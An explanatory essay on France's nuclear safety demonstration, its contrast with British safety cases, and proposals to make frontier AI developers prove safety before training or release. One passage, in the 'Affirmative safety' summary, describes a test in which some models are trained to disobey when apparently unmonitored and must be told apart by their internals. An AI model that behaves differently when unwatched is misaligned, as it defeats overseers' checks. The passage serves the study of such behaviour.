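# The French nuclear safety demonstration (démonstration de sûreté) as a model for regulating frontier AI

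## What must a French nuclear operator demonstrate, and when?

The French nuclear safety demonstration (*démonstration de sûreté nucléaire*) is the body of evidence and argument with which the operator of a nuclear installation shows that accident risks are as low as possible under acceptable economic conditions. Permission to build or start the installation depends on the regulator's examination of it. An operator (*exploitant*) is the person or company that runs an installation or has applied to create one; for France's power reactors, that is Électricité de France (EDF). The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until 1 January 2025, when a merger replaced it with the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR).

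The arrangement interests people concerned with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead. The company must supply the evidence, and the decision goes against it if the evidence falls short.

### The legal test

Under article L. 593-7 of the French Environment Code, excerpted in ASN's seminar slides *Démonstration de sûreté nucléaire* (2014), the State may authorise a new installation only if the operator demonstrates that its technical and organisational measures will prevent or sufficiently limit the risks and drawbacks. "Drawbacks" are the nuisances of normal operation, such as discharges and noise. The safety demonstration is the part of this demonstration that deals with accidents.

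*Arrêté du 7 février 2012* (2012), a ministerial order, defines the safety demonstration in article 1.3 as everything in the operator's safety report (*rapport de sûreté*), or used in it, that justifies the claim that accident risks, radiological or not, and the scale of their consequences are "aussi faibles que possible dans des conditions économiques acceptables" (as low as possible under acceptable economic conditions). The operator makes this claim in light of current knowledge, current practice and the vulnerability of the surroundings.

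The operator does not have to show zero risk. It may argue that a further safety measure would cost too much for the benefit it brings, and the definition sets neither a threshold for excessive cost nor a maximum probability for an accident. But article 2.3.1 of the same order requires the operator to adopt a written policy that puts protection ahead of the economic or industrial advantages of running the plant. The operator and regulator argue case by case over how to reconcile this priority with the allowance for cost. Because the definition refers to current knowledge, the standard also changes over time, so a demonstration that satisfied the regulator thirty years ago may not satisfy it today.

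ASN's *Décision no 2015-DC-0532* (2015), which ASNR last amended in April 2026, sets out what a safety report must contain. It words the test a little differently, requiring the risk to be as low as "reasonably" possible and the operator to use the best available techniques. Adding "reasonably" probably changes little, since the economic clause already allows for cost.

Parliament has since widened the demonstration. A June 2023 law, *Loi n° 2023-491 du 22/06/23* (2023), requires the operator to take account of knowledge about climate change and of its consequences for external hazards. The 2012 order is also under revision. ASNR's *Rapport national de la France pour la réunion du 10e cycle d'examen* (2025) lists the provisions that need to change, including those on subcontracting, waste and the treatment of non-radiological risks in the demonstration. The list does not include defence in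 depth or the deterministic method, both described below.

### What goes into the demonstration

Title III of the order sets out the rules for the whole safety demonstration in just ten articles. These cover industrial irradiators, waste repositories and power reactors alike, so the operator applies them in proportion to the risks. The 2015 decision adds detail and requires a report that a reader can follow on its own. If the operator leaves a supporting study out of the report, it must give the study's purpose, date, reference and conclusions.

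Article 3.1 obliges the operator to apply defence in depth, that is, successive and sufficiently independent levels of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Four levels fall to the operator:

1. Prevent incidents.
2. Detect the incidents that occur all the same, stop them from growing into accidents, and bring the installation back to normal operation or to a safe state.
3. Control the accidents that happen anyway, or at least keep them from getting worse.
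4. Where control has failed, limit the consequences for people and the environment.

ASN's slides add a fifth level, which belongs to the public authorities and includes evacuation and restrictions on food.

Independence matters because two pumps give little protection if the same flood disables both. The order therefore calls, where necessary, for redundancy (more than one item for the same job), diversification (items of different kinds) and physical separation between them. Under the 2015 decision, the operator must describe how it ensures that the failure of one level leaves the others intact. It must also show that its margins are wide enough to avoid cliff-edge effects, in which a small change in conditions causes a sudden jump in damage.

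Article 3.2 requires a cautious deterministic approach, in which the operator assumes that a given failure happens, whatever its probability, and shows that the installation can withstand it. For example, the operator assumes that a pipe in the cooling circuit breaks, even if such pipes hardly ever do. It considers every state the installation might be in when the pipe breaks. It also sets out the conditions under which it assumes the most damaging independent failure in the equipment needed to respond to the accident, such as an emergency pump failing to start. It then calculates the consequences and compares them with criteria it has set in the report.

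The operator could not do this separately for every valve and cable, so it may group internal failures and study a reference event severe enough to cover the whole group, provided that it justifies the grouping. It may also sort reference events into categories, mainly by estimated frequency. The 2015 decision requires categories with more serious consequences to have lower frequencies. Even the deterministic part of the file therefore uses probability, but not to justify leaving an event out.

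The operator must address plausible combinations of initiating events as well as single ones. An initiating event is any internal failure or hazard that could start an incident or accident. The operator must justify the criteria it uses to select the combinations, drawing on operating experience, probabilistic studies and whether one event makes another more likely. Because "plausible" is open to interpretation, an operator and a regulator can disagree about whether the file for a plant is complete.

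Article 3.3 requires the operator to supplement the deterministic analysis with probabilistic analysis, unless it demonstrates that probabilistic analysis is not relevant to the installation. For a power reactor, the safety report must summarise which failures contribute most to the calculated frequencies of fuel damage and radioactive releases. The results can lead the operator to add equipment or change procedures, but they cannot replace the deterministic analysis.

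Articles 3.5 and 3.6 list the hazards that the operator must consider. Those inside the installation include fires, explosions, flooding, dropped loads and fragments thrown off by rotating machinery. Those outside it include earthquakes, extreme weather, aircraft crashes and accidents at neighbouring factories. Both lists also include malicious acts and any other hazard that the operator identifies or the regulator judges necessary, so an operator cannot avoid a difficult scenario by leaving it out. After the reactor starts, article 3.10 requires the operator to monitor changes in the neighbourhood, such as a new factory, and update the demonstration if they alter an external hazard.

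For each incident and accident, article 3.7 requires an estimate of the potential consequences. The assumptions about how much material escapes must be "reasonably pessimistic". The assumptions about how people are exposed may be realistic, but the operator may not count on evacuation or any other protective action by the public authorities. Otherwise, a plant could look safer on paper because the local fire brigade was good. The operator must estimate doses over the short, medium and long term, by age group where necessary, as well as the area affected and, for effects beyond the site, how fast they spread.

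The safety demonstration depends on calculations, which can be wrong, so Article 3.8 requires up-to-date data with references, validated methods that allow for uncertainty and the limits of knowledge, and computer models that the operator has qualified for the domain in which it uses them. A computer model that predicts temperatures well in ordinary operation is not automatically qualified for a severe accident. The operator chooses the criteria for validation and qualification and must justify them.

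### Accidents that the operator must exclude

Article 3.9 deals with accidents that could cause large releases, or dangerous effects off site, too quickly for the authorities to protect the population. The operator must show that such accidents are physically impossible or, if it cannot, that its measures make them extremely improbable with a high degree of confidence ("avec un haut degré de confiance"). Engineers call this "practical elimination", though ASN noted in its slides that the order does not use the expression.

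Physical impossibility is a demanding standard. In the slides' example, an accident requires N tonnes of a dangerous substance and the tank can hold only 90 per cent of N, so the accident cannot happen. The reactor accidents that ASN gave as examples are harder to rule out. They are a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, the draining of a fuel pool until the fuel melts, and a loss of control over the chain reaction after cold water or water with too little neutron-absorbing boron enters the core. A low calculated probability is not enough in such cases. The slides base the "high degree of confidence" on defence in depth, margins, conservative calculation codes, and studies of how much the probabilities change when the assumptions change.

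Under the 2015 decision, the operator does not have to present the consequences of accidents it has excluded, and it leaves those accidents out of the study used to size its on-site emergency plan. The later parts of the safety report therefore offer little help if an exclusion is wrong.

### Who decides, and at what point

The operator builds up the demonstration in stages. Before submitting any application, a company may choose to ask ASNR for an opinion on its safety options, the basic choices it has made about how to make the installation safe. ASNR then identifies the further studies and justifications that an application would need. Its opinion does not replace any later examination.

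Developers of small modular reactors, many of them new companies, have made this preliminary stage busier. According to ASN's annual report for 2024, ASN added a screening phase before it. ASN looked for a complete and stable conceptual design, an in-house team able to discuss every technical topic in the safety file, and enough money for medium-term development. It asked developers whose projects did not seem mature enough to keep working and come back later. Of the ten projects on its list at the end of 2024, only one, from the company Jimmy, had reached an application to create a reactor. EDF had withdrawn its request for an opinion on the safety options of its small reactor, Nuward.

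The first compulsory stage is the creation authorisation. The operator applies to the minister in charge of nuclear safety, with a copy to the regulator, and encloses a preliminary safety report, an impact study, a decommissioning plan and other documents. Much of the detailed design does not exist yet, so the preliminary report cannot prove everything, but it must give reasonable assurance that the operator will be able to confirm the demonstration when it asks to start the installation.

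ASNR examines the file and gives an opinion, but it does not make this decision. The minister drafts a decree, the operator has two months to comment, and the Prime Minister signs it. If the demonstration is insufficient, article L. 593-7 bars the authorisation. If it is sufficient, ASNR can still impose binding requirements on design, construction and operation. The decree sets a deadline for commissioning but no expiry date for the authorisation.

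The rule that nobody builds before the examination is over has a partial exception for new reactors beside existing nuclear sites. Under the 2023 law in the Journal officiel, buildings that will receive nuclear fuel or house safeguard equipment, including their foundations, must wait for the creation authorisation. The operator may begin other work, at its own cost and risk, once it has a separate environmental authorisation. EDF did this at Penly, in Normandy, where it applied in June 2023 to build two EPR2 reactors and began preparatory works after a decree of June 2024. ASNR reported in August 2025 that the creation application was still under examination. The arrangement saves time, but an operator may have spent a lot of money by the time the State decides, which creates the kind of pressure that an examination before construction is supposed to avoid.

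ASNR itself authorises commissioning, which is the first use of nuclear material in the installation. The operator sends ASNR a safety report that describes the installation as built, along with the operating rules and the emergency plan. The report must now contain the detailed demonstration, as reasonable assurance is no longer enough. It must also summarise any significant events the operator has declared and how the operator dealt with them. ASNR grants the authorisation if it finds that the installation meets the objectives and rules of the Environment Code; otherwise, the operator may not load the fuel. After the start-up phase, the operator updates the report again with the results of the start-up tests.

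An operator that later wants to make a substantial modification, such as changing the nature of the installation or increasing its maximum capacity, must go through a procedure similar to the one for a new installation. For lesser but still notable modifications, the operator must either declare the change to ASNR or obtain its authorisation, depending on the importance of the change.

Every ten years the operator must also conduct a periodic review of the whole installation and submit a report to ASNR, which analyses it and may then impose new requirements. For a power reactor past its thirty-fifth year of operation, the report goes to a public inquiry, and five years later the operator must account for what it has done about the requirements. A reactor under review generally keeps running unless the regulator intervenes, whereas before commissioning the operator cannot proceed until the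 regulator is satisfied. The operator must still supply the evidence for the review, but a delay in doing so does not automatically hold up operation.

### The Flamanville vessel and Creusot Forge

EDF began building Flamanville 3, France's first EPR-type reactor, in December 2007, and ASN authorised its commissioning on 7 May 2024. The problem most relevant to the safety demonstration in those sixteen years concerned the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core.

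The operator has to exclude sudden rupture of the vessel, because the plant has no adequate second line of defence against it. The argument for exclusion depends on the metal's composition, how it was forged, and its toughness, which is its ability to stop a small flaw from growing into a long crack. In 2015 ASN announced that the steel in parts of the vessel's head and bottom contained too much carbon. Excess carbon reduces toughness, and tests on a comparable forging had given toughness values below those required by the rules on nuclear pressure equipment.

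This removed evidence the demonstration relied on, though it did not prove the vessel unsafe. Industry had to replace that evidence. EDF and the manufacturer, Areva, had similar forgings destructively tested to show that even the weaker steel was tough enough for the stresses it would meet, including those of an accident.

ASN accepted the argument in an opinion of October 2017, with conditions. The anomaly had reduced the margins, so EDF would have to carry out additional inspections of the affected parts during the reactor's life. EDF could do this for the bottom of the vessel, but nobody had established that the inspections were feasible for the head, so ASN limited the head's use to the end of 2024. When the start-up was delayed, ASN agreed that EDF could instead replace the head at the reactor's first long maintenance outage. ASN had thus accepted a time limit in place of evidence that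 EDF could not supply. This may be a sensible way to manage a small residual doubt, a sign of how difficult it is to refuse approval once the vessel is installed and the reactor is built around it, or both.

The forgings came from Creusot Forge, an Areva plant in Burgundy. In 2016, a review of the plant's manufacturing files, some of them decades old, found that staff had altered or left out test results in some records. EDF then had to review the plant's files for components already in use in its reactors. The dispute over the Flamanville steel had been about how to interpret honestly reported measurements, but at Creusot the parties could not assume that the measurements had been honestly reported.

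The 2012 order contains rules against this sort of failure. People other than those who did the work must check any activity important for protection, and the records must allow someone to verify compliance afterwards. The operator must supervise its suppliers' work on such activities itself and may not contract out that supervision. The Journal officiel notice lists supervision of outside firms among the order's new provisions. These rules make a false record harder to produce and easier to trace, but they do not make it visible in the safety report. A regulator can test the report's reasoning, assumptions and choice of model, but a false measurement that agrees with the rest of the paperwork will go unnoticed unless someone checks the workshop's original records or the metal itself.

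## How does it differ from a British safety case?

In Britain too, a company must convince a regulator that a reactor is safe before running it. It does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The usual description of the French rules as prescriptive and the British ones as goal-based is only partly right.

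### Licence, principles and ALARP

Britain began licensing nuclear sites in the late 1950s, after an accident at a military plant in west Cumbria. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now grants the licences and enforces their conditions. *Lessons learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment process*, by Jones, Moscrop and other ONR staff, singles out two conditions that bear on a new reactor. The licensee must have an adequate safety case for its operations, and it must have operating rules that set the limits of safe operation.

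Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and more detailed technical guides to judge whether a case is adequate. These are guidance for ONR's staff and are not legally binding on operators. One principle is that the designer should rank safety functions by importance and build the equipment for each function to a matching standard.

A safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the claim is that the reactor will shut down if its cooling fails. That claim depends on smaller ones, for example that sensors will detect the loss of flow and that the control rods will drop even if the main computer has crashed. Test records and calculations are the evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that links them to the claim. An inspector who disagrees can then point to the step that fails.

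A British operator must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to Jones and colleagues, the operator considers each measure that would reduce a risk, and may reject it only if the cost and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Because of the word "grossly", the operator may still have to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. Some risks are so high that the operator must reduce them whatever the benefits of the activity, barring exceptional reasons. In practice the judgement is more qualitative than numerical, and the law treats relevant good practice as an example of an accepted balance between risk and cost.

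The French test also considers cost, but its definition contains no equivalent of "grossly". As written, the British test therefore makes it harder for an operator to refuse an expensive improvement.

ONR uses a numerical cut-off for the faults that the deterministic part of a safety case must cover, whereas the French order gives none. The operator may leave out a fault that would occur less than once in 100,000 years, or one whose radiation dose would be insignificant even without protection. ONR may still ask whether the operator has reduced the risk from an omitted fault as far as reasonably practicable. For the remaining faults, the tolerable dose is higher for rarer faults.

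### Prescriptive or goal-based?

Prescriptive regulation specifies the means, such as a design feature or a method of analysis, while goal-based regulation sets the safety result and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means. Mott MacDonald's *Nuclear Regulatory Approach France vs UK* (2026), a set of slides from an engineering consultancy that advises ONR, describes a "prescriptive and regulation-driven model" in France and a British model that allows more freedom of method but demands high-quality evidence. A later slide calls the prescriptive label for France "nuanced".

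Five years earlier, however, ASN's director general had praised "objective-based, non-prescriptive regulation" in *Transformation at French Nuclear Safety Authority* (Gupta, 2021). He preferred an engineer's approach to a lawyer's and warned that too many rules bring complexity.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing France with different countries. Gupta was speaking at a conference of the American nuclear regulator. In *Vers une convergence internationale des réglementations en matière de sûreté nucléaire ?*, Rigail and Collet (2020), both senior ASN officials, describe the American rules as extremely detailed and prescriptive about means. French rules look loose compared with those but strict compared with British ones. The heads of the British and French regulators discussed how to rely more on "objective based safety" when they met in March 2026 (ONR, 2026), so the goal-based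 approach evidently appeals to both.

The 2012 order is prescriptive about the analysis but much less so about the plant. It specifies safety functions, such as controlling the chain reaction and removing heat, lists hazards, and requires deterministic methods, but the operator decides how many pumps to install and justifies the number. A British licensee must also identify faults systematically and comprehensively, but it draws up the list itself, and the expectations about how to do so are set out in guidance. The licensee also has more freedom over the form of the argument.

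That freedom can narrow in practice. When EDF and Areva brought the EPR to Britain, they noted in their *Comparison of EPR design with HSE/NII SAPs* (2008) that a design cannot strictly "comply" with an assessment principle. But they then went through the principles one by one for more than 150 pages, with entries that open by saying that the EPR "is considered to comply".

France's reactors are also more standardised than Britain's. EDF runs 57 reactors in France, nearly all of them built in a few standard series, so much of one demonstration can serve many plants and the regulator can make the same demands of a whole series. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), from the British energy department DESNZ, shows that an EDF subsidiary also runs all nine of Britain's operating reactors. But eight of them are gas-cooled and one is a pressurised water reactor, the type France uses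 throughout its fleet, so a British argument is harder to reuse from one plant to another.

### A French system with few rules

France adopted its lists of requirements late. It has a long tradition of codifying rules, but Mangeon and Pallez (2017) observe in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* that the nuclear industry seems to have escaped it for decades. Until 2006, nuclear safety control rested on a single article of a 1961 law about air pollution and smells. André-Claude Lacoste, who led the regulator from 1993 to 2012, recalled in ASN's *Contrôle n° 197* (2014) that some of his deputies in 1993 believed there was no law at all.

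France instead had a technical dialogue, in which the operator, the experts and the regulator argued at length over the engineering until the regulator took a position. The head of the regulator set out the most important positions in "Grandes Lettres" (great letters) to the operators. Lacoste and his German counterpart jointly signed letters that set the main safety options of the EPR, although these letters had hardly any legal force and existed only in English.

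From 1980 the regulator also published "fundamental safety rules", but an operator could depart from them if it demonstrated another way to reach the same result. British guidance works in a similar way today.

The regulator could still be forceful. By Lacoste's account, it suspended operation or refused a restart five to ten times a year. In 2000, after two years of rising incidents at the Dampierre plant, he told some 800 employees that he would close it unless matters improved within six months. He made the threat without considering whether the regulations allowed it, and matters did improve.

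Lacoste thought the system worked only because the operators accepted it. Rigail and Collet link its informality to the very small number of organisations involved, and concede that it makes the French approach hard to explain abroad, let alone export. A 2006 law gave ASN independence and the power to impose real sanctions, and the 2012 order turned much existing practice into binding requirements. EDF's Dominique Minière, interviewed in the same issue of ASN's review, accepted the need to codify but warned against taking responsibility away from the operator.

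### Who checks the file

Until the end of 2024, the experts in this dialogue had their own institution, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). It examined the operator's files and advised ASN, which made the decision. Standing groups of specialists, including academics and foreign regulators, gave further opinions. The parliamentary report *Les conséquences d'une éventuelle réorganisation de l'ASN et de l'IRSN* (Fugit and Piednoir, 2023) quotes with approval the maxim "Démontrer la sûreté, c'est confronter des doutes" (to demonstrate safety is to confront doubts with one another). The operator should feel able to disclose its own doubts, and the experts should be willing to raise risks that are still hypothetical.

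A law that the National Assembly passed in May 2024, by 260 votes to 259, merged IRSN and ASN into ASNR. *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* (Lorino, 2024) objects that the merger weakens the separation of expertise from decision-making. The decision-maker is under economic pressure, because shutting down a large reactor costs about 1.2 million euros a day. Experts in a separate body can assess the risk in relative calm, and their opinion helps the decision-maker resist that pressure. Separation also helped the public follow the process, because advice that passed from IRSN to ASN was easy to publish, and IRSN had put such opinions online since 2016.

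Fugit and Piednoir, reporting before the law passed, thought people exaggerated the old separation between ASN and IRSN. IRSN answered to five ministries, so only ASN was independent in law. ASN also did much of the expert work itself, particularly on research installations, waste and fuel plants. At the time, it was handling 74 per cent of the 40 ongoing periodic reviews entirely in-house. Its own pressure equipment specialists had produced decisions that industry found severe.

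Their proposed safeguards were to preserve the experts' independence, increase resources, improve transparency and strengthen Parliament's role. Transparency is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. Readers can see where the experts' opinion and the decision differ only if ASNR publishes the two separately. The merger also brings France closer to Britain, where ONR's own specialists assess safety cases with help from consultants.

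### The EPR under two regulators

EDF and Areva submitted the EPR to Britain's Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary review of a reactor design before anyone builds it. The assessment ran from 2008 to 2012, while an EPR was already under construction in France at Flamanville 3. In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, which required 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. ONR (2024) responded by reviewing its own influence on the design.

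Some of ONR's demands matched those of other regulators. The original control and safety systems all ran on software, and their two technologies came from the same company, so one hidden error might have disabled both. The British, Finnish and French regulators jointly asked for improvements. Hinkley Point C and Finland's Olkiluoto 3 have a hard-wired back-up that uses no software. At Flamanville, where the design was further advanced, EDF instead duplicated some safety functions across the two existing systems. The three regulators agreed on the problem but accepted different solutions, as goal-based regulation is meant to allow.

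On other points ONR asked for more than the French design offered:

- **Fire doors.** At the time, Flamanville 3 relied on staff procedures to keep doors in fire barriers closed. ONR wanted a system that would detect an open door.
- **The most critical components.** ONR wanted extra toughness tests, analysis of how large a defect the metal could tolerate, and proof that inspections would find such defects. ASN had additional demands of its own, on the uniformity of the steel in the vessel's domes, which is where the Flamanville problem later appeared.
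- **Insulation.** ONR asked for a demonstration that loose fibres could not block the cooling after a pipe break. NNB GenCo eventually replaced most of the fibrous material with metal, and the EPR2 design for France does much the same.
- **The spent fuel pool.** EDF and Areva had left certain leaks out of the analysis on the ground that the components were too unlikely to fail. ONR required them to study the consequences, and NNB GenCo later added second barriers.

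The fuel pool shows that the two regulators were used to reading different kinds of files. ONR's inspectors visited French plants and found that the pool design drew on extensive operating experience, but the file contained no justification for the pool like the one it gave for the reactor. The file predated the 2012 order, so it is poor evidence of what the current French rules would allow.

ONR could not identify all 7,000 changes. It believes about 5,000 date from basic design work between 2014 and 2018, for which no breakdown exists, and 2,000 from detailed design in 2019. Only 7 per cent of the changes in the detailed phase had a significant impact, and some of those were significant only for cost or schedule. Extrapolating from that phase, ONR expects safety-significant changes related to its regulation were only a small percentage of the earlier 5,000. EDF and Areva had proposed 82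 changes during the Generic Design Assessment, partly in response to ONR and partly because of lessons from other EPR projects. ONR estimates that the building modifications agreed during the assessment account for less than 5 per cent of the concrete and steel in the main civil works.

ONR was judging its own conduct, and nobody can check that expectation without the missing breakdown. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much work they required. The new control architecture helped to double the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36. The extra cabinets produced more heat and needed more ventilation and space. Two buildings gained a floor. ONR acknowledges that the work was harder than EDF and Areva had estimated.

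Yet the companies never argued that any of these changes was grossly disproportionate. ONR regards the changes it reviewed as proportionate. A company seeking approval may also find it easier to agree to a change than to contest it, in which case the legal allowance for cost protects the operator less than it appears to.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that whoever writes one knows from the start what the conclusion must be, and may look for reasons to reach it. The way EDF and Areva set aside the leaks illustrates this.

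The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the military regime had fallen into "paper safety", with long, obscure documents that the ministry routinely outsourced to industry.

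Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees confirmation bias as a wider problem. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence in favour and discount the rest, so she would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe. Sujan (2016) also cites Leveson as finding little evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight.

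Defenders can reply that the Nimrod case was badly written and badly checked. Haddon-Cave himself proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to point their writers towards what might go wrong. Sujan notes that high-hazard industries accept safety cases as a way to show a disciplined approach to risk. A sceptical examiner can also catch a motivated argument, as ONR did with the fuel pool. This is a fair defence of good safety cases, but evidence that safety cases work in general is still missing.

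The French demonstration avoids only part of the criticism. The deterministic method and the compulsory list of hazards stop an operator from dropping a scenario just because its engineers feel confident. But the order defines the demonstration as whatever justifies the claim that risks are low enough, so a French author also argues for a conclusion fixed in advance. Bias can also enter wherever the order leaves room for judgement, such as when deciding which combinations of events are plausible.

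Lists also carry a risk. Witnesses told Fugit and Piednoir that control by checklist, which they associated with the United States, makes operators passive and ends in a "contrôle papier", an inspection of paperwork. France has guarded against both kinds of paper safety by having a second group of engineers whose job is to doubt the first. Since 2025, those engineers have worked for the body that makes the decision.

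## Who wants AI developers to carry a similar burden, and what does the law require now?

No AI proposal appears to mention the *démonstration de sûreté*. Two European texts name ASN, but neither describes what a French operator has to demonstrate. The other authors who want AI developers to prove safety in advance cite nuclear regulation in general, or American, British or international practice. The principle that the licensee has primary responsibility for safety is not specific to France. ASN's *Annual report 2024* lists it among the international principles that the European nuclear safety directive of 2009, as amended in 2014, largely incorporates.

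The proposals also differ in whether the developer must prove that its model is safe or a public body must test it. This difference matters most when evidence is thin. If a state laboratory runs out of time without finding a problem, a testing regime may allow the model's release, while a French burden of proof would make the developer wait until it could show that the model was safe.

### The texts that name the ASN

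*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a paper from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, calls for a national AI authority to be set up in two steps. The government would first create an evaluation centre, with 40 to 50 staff to test the most advanced models and at least ten more to help companies comply with European law. Parliament would then turn the centre into an independent authority that also supervised general-purpose AI directly. The paper argues that the authority should be independent because a government that wants to stay at the forefront of AI has a reason to play down the risks.

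The paper cites the ASN as an authority that made sure the nuclear industry assessed and managed its risks. It also praises the ASN's partnership with IRSN, the expert institute, whose budget of €288 million was about four times the ASN's €68 million. That ratio is a slightly misleading guide to the cost of examining safety files, because only €83.5 million of IRSN's budget went on technical support for the ASN. The paper calls the comparison between nuclear and AI limited and offers it "simplement à titre d'exemple" (simply as an example), since AI does not yet have dedicated infrastructure or a direct industrial footprint in France.

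Institut Montaigne would have the state do the testing, using the access to models that companies promised governments at the British AI summit in November 2023. It never asks developers to submit a demonstration and wait for approval. France took a version of the first step in early 2025, when it created INESIA, an evaluation institute that brings together existing public bodies and has no regulatory powers.

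The Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes, a French body that advises on digital policy, also called for an independent AI authority in the same month. However, CSNP (2024) proposed an international treaty modelled on the law of the sea or of airspace.

The second text to name the ASN, Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. It lists the ASN beside the American and British regulators as a body that defines acceptable risk, while operators have to prove that their plants are safe. The paper describes the French system imprecisely. It refers to numerical risk thresholds and to licences that the ASN periodically extends, but the French legal definition sets no maximum probability and a creation decree has no expiry date.

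Their main argument does not depend on these details. In the four older industries, public authorities set the acceptable level of risk and companies prove that they meet it. In AI, the authors found, companies set the level themselves, and state institutes tested models only if the companies let them. The companies' choices also differed. Under the policies published by October 2024, if a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic would have halted development until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI would have withheld the model from release but could have continued developing it.

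Behrens and Özcan therefore want developers to provide proof, measured against a public standard. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* recommended a version of this to governments before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its proposals were that governments agree on interim thresholds, based on computing power and on capabilities such as self-replication, and create national regulators by the end of that year. The summit's declaration set no thresholds.

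### Proof before training or release

The demand that developers carry the burden of proof took shape in 2023 as a criticism of "responsible scaling policies". Under these voluntary policies, a company promises stronger safeguards once tests show that its models have dangerous capabilities. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first written for the 2023 British summit, argues that such policies presume a model safe until somebody shows otherwise. It proposes that companies supply evidence of safety before developing any system above a certain amount of computing power, and cites nuclear safety as a precedent. Only an international consortium could develop AI above a higher limit, set at 10²⁴ operations, about the scale of ChatGPT at the time. The plan would therefore have come close to banning further scaling by private companies.

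*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) outlines a scheme in which a regulator would list categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each. The developer would have to show that its activities stayed below every limit. As examples, the paper suggests limits of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The table of limits gives no time period for these probabilities. A real rule would need one, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is far greater than the same risk over a model's whole life.

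The developer could use evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. For the internal workings, testers might train some models to disobey when they appear to be unmonitored, then mix them with others that behave identically in the test. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models by inspecting their internals alone. The file would also cover the company, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

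Wasil and colleagues take their nuclear example from the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designs to keep the frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. An AI rule copied from the French test would be different. Under affirmative safety, a developer could stop making improvements once the risk was below the limit, whereas a French operator must keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost too much, and must also supply a deterministic analysis.

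*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a system of approval regulation, in which a company may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The system is based on the American procedure for certifying aircraft types. Before starting a very large training run, a developer would need a training authorisation, and its application would describe the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the results satisfied the requirements, the regulator would approve the model, with conditions on how the developer could deploy it and keep it safe afterwards.

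This is the early proposal closest to the French sequence of creation and commissioning authorisations. The itemised list would leave developers less freedom than French operators have in designing a plant. *Certified Safe* also identifies an obvious loophole, which is that a company could use an unapproved model internally.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats licensing as only one possible use of a safety case. A regulator with no power to block a release could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, and learn from them. It could later use them to judge whether developers had managed their risks well enough. Either way, the developer has to overcome a starting assumption that the system is unsafe. The paper draws its precedents from British and American nuclear regulation, and from petrochemicals and railways.

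The paper gives six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules:

- Experts do not know which precise measures would make the product safe.
- Rules are hard to change once they exist.
- Companies know much more than the regulator.
- The activity is very risky.
- Few companies fall under the requirement.
- Those companies can afford the cost.

Buhl and colleagues think most of these are likely to hold for frontier AI. They are less sure about the level of risk, on which experts disagree, but find it hard to rule out that future systems will be very dangerous.

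The condition about knowledge supports the paper's proposal less clearly than the others do. A developer that knows far more than the regulator is the right party to write the case, but the regulator will also struggle to find the flaws in it. The paper acknowledges a related danger, that regulators may come to rely on industry for information and develop less expertise of their own. French nuclear regulation dealt with this by funding a large body of public experts, the part of the system that Institut Montaigne noticed.

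*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that legislators begin with broad principles and write more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. Regulators would closely supervise compliance with the principles while building up their own capacity. French nuclear regulation developed in roughly this sequence, with decades of technical dialogue before the binding order of 2012. But the French regulator dealt with a handful of organisations and a technology that changed slowly, so the precedent is of little help in judging how quickly an AI regulator would have to move from principles to rules.

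### Proposals since 2025

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes phasing in regulatory approval for the largest training runs. Developers would first notify the government of these runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, and eventually they would need the regulator's approval before training. Under this proposal, a run should not go ahead unless the regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough. Belfield cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the use of safety cases in nuclear power.

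Regulators would also decide whether to allow a model's release, based on tests by independent bodies such as state AI safety institutes. The plan therefore relies mainly on the developer's argument before training and on outside testing afterwards. A government could enforce the plan by denying uncooperative companies the large concentrations of advanced chips they need. Belfield concedes that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms made computing power less important.

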